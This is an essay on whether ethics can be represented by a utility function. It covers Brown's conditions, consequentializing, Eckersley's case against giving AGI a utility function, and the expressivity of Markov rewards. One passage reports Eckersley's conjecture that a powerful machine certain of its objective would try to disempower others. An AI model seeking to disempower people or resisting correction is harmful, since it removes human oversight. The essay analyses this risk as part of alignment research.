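- No dilemmas: at least one alternative is always right.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in one situation, then y is wrong in every situation in which x is also available.

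It is easy to see that maximizing a single complete ranking satisfies these conditions. For the other direction, we count x as at least as good as y if x is right when x and y are the only alternatives. Because there are no dilemmas, at least one of them is right, so this ranking is complete. The proof that it is transitive is more interesting:

1. Suppose x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, but x is not at least as good as z.
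2. Then x is wrong when the choice is between x and z, so z is right. By dominance, x is also wrong when all three are available.
3. If y were right when all three are available, dominance would make x wrong in a choice between x and y. But x is right in that choice, so y must be wrong when all three are available.
4. By the same reasoning, if z were right when all three are available, y would be wrong in a choice between y and z. So z is wrong too.
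5. All three alternatives are therefore wrong, which contradicts the assumption that there are no dilemmas.

We still have to show that the right choices in larger sets are the best ones. Suppose x is right in some set. Then x must be at least as good as every alternative y. Otherwise y would be right and x wrong in a choice between the two, and dominance would make x wrong in the larger set. Now suppose x is wrong in the set. Then some y in the set is right, and dominance makes x wrong in a choice between x and y, so x is not as good as y. Agent neutrality ensures that everyone has the same ranking.

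The theorem guarantees a ranking but not a utility function. For example, a theory on which an act is right if and only if its outcome is best according to leximin meets all three conditions, but if welfare can take any real value, the ranking violates the countability condition. Dreier's recipe doesn't guarantee a real-valued utility function either. To represent an absolute prohibition on breaking promises, he gives broken promises a "lexically prior negative weight", but whether a real-valued function can represent that priority depends on how many levels the prohibited thing has. Peterson uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals, so "utility function" in his claim does not always mean a real-valued function.

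### When a theory breaks Brown's conditions

A theory that fails one of these conditions may still provide a utility function for outcomes. For example, a theory might hold that violating a right is always wrong, even when every available act violates one. This theory allows dilemmas, so its right acts are not the best acts according to any complete ranking. Peterson suggests representing a dilemma by a cycle in which A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A, so that every act has a better alternative. But a cycle violates transitivity, so no utility function can represent it. The cycle also seems unnecessary, because someone who believes in dilemmas can say that violating five rights is worse than violating one and still hold that both acts are wrong. The number of violations, with a minus sign, is then a utility function for the outcomes, although the best available act is not always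 right.

Violations of dominance can have quite different explanations. Theodore Sider's self-other utilitarianism permits an act if it maximizes either total welfare or the total welfare of everyone except the agent. In Brown's example, the agent and one other person can have these levels of welfare:

| World | Agent | Other person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 1 |

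If all three worlds are available, the agent may choose P, which has the highest total, or Q, which is as good as P for the other person, but not R. If P is unavailable, she may choose either Q or R, because their totals are equal. This violates dominance, since Q was right and R wrong when P was available. The theory uses two functions, each of which ranks all three worlds, and permits any act that is best on at least one of them. It therefore has no single ranking.

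Brown also imagines a utilitarian who thinks we cannot compare one person's welfare with another's. This utilitarian forbids an act only if some alternative is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Suppose three acts would give two people welfare levels of (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). If all three are available, (1, 0) is wrong because (2, 0) is better for the first person and no worse for the second, while (0, 1) is permissible. If only (0, 1) and (1, 0) are available, both are permissible. Dominance fails again, this time because the utilitarian's ranking of outcomes is incomplete.

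Brown shows that when a theory gives different people different aims, we can't identify a single good by ranking pairs of a world and a person, because too many such rankings would fit the theory. Each person's choices depend on how outcomes rank for that person, so the theory doesn't determine how an outcome for Abe compares with an outcome for Bert. Brown concludes that on such theories there are many things to maximize, one for each person. This defeats the claim that one function represents the whole theory, but a function may still represent what a particular person should do.

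### Representing a theory and explaining it

Even if a theory meets all of Brown's conditions and the countability condition, its defenders may deny that the utility function helps explain why acts are right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross argued that if broken promises are bad, they are bad only because it is wrong to break a promise. Portmore instead thinks that our reasons to prefer one outcome to another explain our reasons to act. Both sides can use the same function, so its existence does not help us choose between them.

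Two moral theories can agree about which acts are right and still disagree about what makes them right. Suppose somebody thinks that acts are right because God wills them, and that God always wills us to maximize happiness. She agrees with a utilitarian about every act, but if she became convinced that God willed cruelty, she would have to conclude that cruelty was right, and the utilitarian would not. Dreier thinks a theory and its consequentialized version are the same theory in different notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. The analogy fails because two ways of writing a temperature can't differ in what they imply, as these two theories do.

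Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, makes a related objection to Dreier's assumption that we have no idea of a good outcome apart from the idea of what we ought to choose. He borrows a theory from Robert Nozick on which we should maximize the happiness of all living beings, but may never use or sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and we can weigh one being's happiness against another's, whereas the restriction only divides acts into those it permits and those it forbids. So the theory's defenders have good reason to say that happiness makes outcomes better, while the restriction limits how we may pursue happiness.

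A single ranking of acts by how worthy of choice they are can hide this difference. In one of Schroeder's examples, a doctor secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. Many people would say the act has a better outcome than the permissible alternatives but is still wrong. A ranking that puts every permissible act above every wrong one must place the vaccination below the worst permissible act, at best next to an act such as giving slightly too little to charity. We can recover the difference by using one function for the goodness of outcomes and a separate test for the restriction.

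Schroeder also notices that Portmore and Dreier cannot both be right. If "good" just means "worthy of choice", the claim that we may always bring about the best outcome is trivial, so it cannot be the attractive idea that makes consequentialism more plausible than its rivals. The existence of a representation does not favour consequentialism either. We can turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory by stipulating that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximizes happiness. Another commenter on the forum post observed that utilitarianism is also a theory with one rule, to maximize utility.

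Some philosophers want a function only for practical purposes. Seth Lazar consequentializes his theory so that he can use decision theory when the facts are uncertain. This is reasonable, but the theory's verdicts about cases where the outcomes are known don't determine the numbers he needs. Suppose a theory forbids killing one person to save ten. We can represent this by a loss of K for the killing and 10 for the ten deaths, for any K above 10. Now suppose an act would certainly save the ten but has a 20% chance of killing a bystander. Not acting has a loss of 10. If K is 20, the expected loss from acting is 4, so we should act. If K is 100, it is 20, so we should not. Both values of K fit the original prohibition, so we need to know more about how the theory treats risk before we can use either of them.

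A function can also influence the people who use it. Schroeder discusses analyses of the cost-effectiveness of health care, the simplest of which add up benefits regardless of who receives them. Economists know how to include a concern for distribution. But Christopher Murray, in a major article on measuring health for these analyses, proposed including such values only if there was a consensus about them, and left distribution out because the evidence conflicted. Schroeder thinks that decisions have probably been less sensitive to distribution as a result, although most people believe it matters. This is a good reason to choose a function carefully, but it presupposes that a function sensitive to distribution exists.

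Someone who says that ethics is not a utility function may be right if she means that no function explains why acts are right or outcomes are good. She can claim this without denying any of the six demands, but she needs a separate argument for it.

### Should an advanced AI have a utility function?

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applies these questions to machines. His paper has the subtitle "or why your AGI should not have a utility function", where AGI is artificial general intelligence. He is concerned with systems that affect who lives and how well, such as autonomous weapons or software that allocates doctors' time. His main evidence is a group of theorems by Arrhenius about populations of different sizes. The simplest one that Eckersley describes uses four conditions, which we can state roughly as follows:

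- Quality: some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, with very low positive welfare.
- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make a population worse.
- Inequality aversion: if we add enough badly off people to a well-off group, it is at least as good for everyone to have the same welfare, slightly above that of the badly off.
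- Egalitarian dominance: an equal population is better than another of the same size if each of its members is better off than everyone in the other.

The four populations in this table show the conflict. We can suppose that 10 people at welfare 100 are enough for the quality condition, that 3 counts as very low welfare, and that 990 people are enough for inequality aversion.

| Population | Members and welfare | Total | Average |
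|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Mixed | 10 people at 101, 990 at 1 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Low | 1,000 people at 2 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Low+ | 1,000 people at 3 | 3,000 | 3 |

By dominance addition, Mixed is at least as good as High. By inequality aversion, Low is at least as good as Mixed, and by egalitarian dominance, Low+ is better than Low. By transitivity, Low+ is better than High. But the quality condition implies that High is at least as good as Low+.

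The theorem shows that no transitive ranking meets all four conditions, which does not imply that any particular transitive ranking lacks a utility function. Total welfare and average welfare, the last two columns of the table, are both utility functions. Total welfare ranks Low+ above High, so it violates the quality condition. Average welfare ranks High above Mixed, so it violates dominance addition. A person who accepts either ranking has to give up a plausible condition, but a utility function still represents her ranking. Only someone who insists on all four conditions has no utility function, because her judgements are not transitive.

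Eckersley knows that one can respond by giving up a condition, as many population ethicists do. He objects that it would be irresponsible to build one answer into a powerful machine when we are so uncertain, and have so little political agreement, about which condition to give up. This may well be good advice, but it depends on our ignorance and disagreement. It would apply even if one of the functions were correct, so it cannot show that none is.

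He also argues that we cannot avoid the problem by letting a machine learn its objective from human feedback. He is right that any complete and transitive ranking the machine learns must violate at least one of the conditions. The training, rather than a decision of ours, would then determine which condition is given up.

### What uncertain rankings add

Eckersley proposes two ways to make a machine's objective uncertain. The first is to leave some comparisons open. He proves that at least two comparisons in the cycle must then be open, for the same reason that one gap was not enough in the series of pains. For example, we can use a set of functions containing total and average welfare. These two functions disagree about High and Mixed, and about High and Low+, which leaves those comparisons open, but they agree about the other two steps. The resulting ranking is incomplete, so no single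 utility function represents it.

The other proposal is to give the machine probabilities for which outcome is better. Eckersley proves that if n conditions form a cycle, at least one of them must have at least a 1/n chance of being violated. This is because every complete and transitive ranking violates at least one of the conditions, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1 and cannot all be below 1/n. With four conditions, at least one has at least a 25% chance of being violated. If the machine assigns a 50% probability each to total and average welfare being correct, the quality condition and dominance addition each have a 50% chance of being violated.

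This second proposal is compatible with the existence of a correct utility function. Each ranking to which the machine gives some probability may have a utility function, and the machine may only be uncertain which is correct. Its choices then depend on its decision rule. It could put the functions on a common scale and maximize their probability-weighted average, which is itself a utility function. In the table, the average of the last two columns is 550 for High, 1,001 for Mixed and Low, and 1,501.5 for Low+. The machine would therefore rank the four populations just as total welfare does, although it gives average welfare a probability of one half. Eckersley makes a similar point about fixed exchange rates between totals and averages, which can let one dominate the other as the population grows.

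He prefers rules that make use of the uncertainty. A machine could take the act most likely to be best if its probability of being best is far enough above the next act's, and otherwise ask a human supervisor. It should not compare outcomes two at a time and choose whichever is more likely to be better. Suppose it gives a probability of one third to each of the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, from best to worst. Then A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, each with a probability of two thirds. The machine would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, even though all three possible rankings are transitive.

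Eckersley also conjectures that a powerful machine that is certain of its open-ended objective will nearly always try to disempower others, and that one with uncertain objectives will do so only if others threaten a wide range of objectives. If the conjectures are true, they give us a strong reason to build uncertain machines. But he does not prove them, and uncertainty about values may not be enough, because a machine that maximizes the average with no prospect of learning more behaves just like one that is certain of the averaged function. The benefit would have to come from the uncertain machine's willingness to ask, wait or accept correction.

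### Objectives that are sums of rewards

In reinforcement learning, a machine receives a number called a reward after each step and learns to maximize the expected total. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that we can think of all goals and purposes this way. This is much stronger than claiming that a utility function represents each goal, because it also requires ranking uncertain outcomes by their expected utility and treating that utility as a sum over time. Usually the reward is also "Markov", meaning that it depends only on the latest step.

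*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that Markov rewards cannot express some simple tasks. In one example, a machine has two states and two actions, and must take a different action in each state. We can picture the states as two rooms that it visits in turn, pressing a red or a blue button in each. For red then blue to be better than red twice, blue must earn more than red in the second room. But for blue then red to be better than blue twice, red must earn more than blue there. This is the same contradiction as in the Kantian case. The task still has a utility function, which is 1 if the colours differ and 0 if they match, but not an additive one. In the other example, the machine must keep moving in the same direction on a grid, but its state records only its position. If we add the direction of its last move to the state, a Markov reward can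 express the task by penalizing every change of direction. As with virtue and happiness, the right choice of features can turn an interaction into a sum.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies (rules for choosing an action in every state) for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all the conditions they tested, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The researchers also give an efficient method for finding a suitable reward in a finite environment, or showing that there is none. They do not consider rewards that depend on the whole history, partly because such rewards are hard to learn when histories are long.

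*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) showed that if someone's preferences about uncertain histories satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, those rewards can add up to the value of the whole history. The axioms guarantee her a utility function u for histories, and the reward for each step can be the amount by which it changes u. In Chisholm's example, a painting is worth 5, a piece of music 4, two similar paintings 9, and a painting with music 10. A person who starts with a painting gets a reward of 5, and then 4 for a similar painting or 5 for the music. If she starts with the music, she gets 4 and then 6 for the painting. These rewards add up correctly, but like the values of Brown's denials, they are derived from the values of wholes and do not explain those values.

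For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting a step t before two histories A and B multiply the difference in their values by a number γ(t) from 0 to 1:

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)).

The discount γ(t) may depend on the step, but not on what follows it. Chisholm's values violate this axiom. Let t be contemplating a painting, A a similar painting and B the music. The left side is 9 − 10 = −1, and u(A) − u(B) is 5 − 4 = 1, so γ(t) would have to be −1. That would reverse the order of the two histories, which no permitted discount can do. A Markov reward therefore cannot represent a preference for variety unless the latest step includes a record of what the person has already contemplated.

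*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies three classes of task: those with several objectives, those in which risk matters, and "modal" tasks, in which it matters what the machine could do as well as what it does. It gives conditions for deciding when a Markov reward can express a task's ordering of policies. We can apply our own test to examples of each class, and to a designer who cannot compare justice with mercy.

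| Goal | First demand it fails | Can a reward based on the whole history express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Press different buttons in the two rooms | Additivity | Yes |
| Maximize the expected square root of total benefit | Additivity over time | Yes |
| Maximize expected benefit minus a penalty for its variance | Expectational form | No |
| Minimize the risk of an accident, then maximize speed | Expectational form | No |
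| Stay able to return to the start | A single ranking of histories | Only if the history records what was possible |
| Serve justice and mercy, which are incomparable | Completeness | No |

Two of these goals are risk-averse, but only the variance penalty conflicts with expected utility. With the square root, each extra unit of benefit counts for less when the machine has already produced a lot, so the reward for a step depends on earlier steps. Recording the total so far solves this problem. A variance penalty depends on how the possible histories compare with one another, and no single history contains that information.

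Giving accident avoidance strict priority over speed raises the same problems under risk as giving deaths strict priority over headaches. A designer could compare lists of numbers instead of single numbers, or accept that a large enough gain in speed is worth a small risk. For justice and mercy, she could use a set of functions. The machine could then reject any policy that is worse than another on all of them, but it would need another rule, or a person, to choose between the remaining policies.
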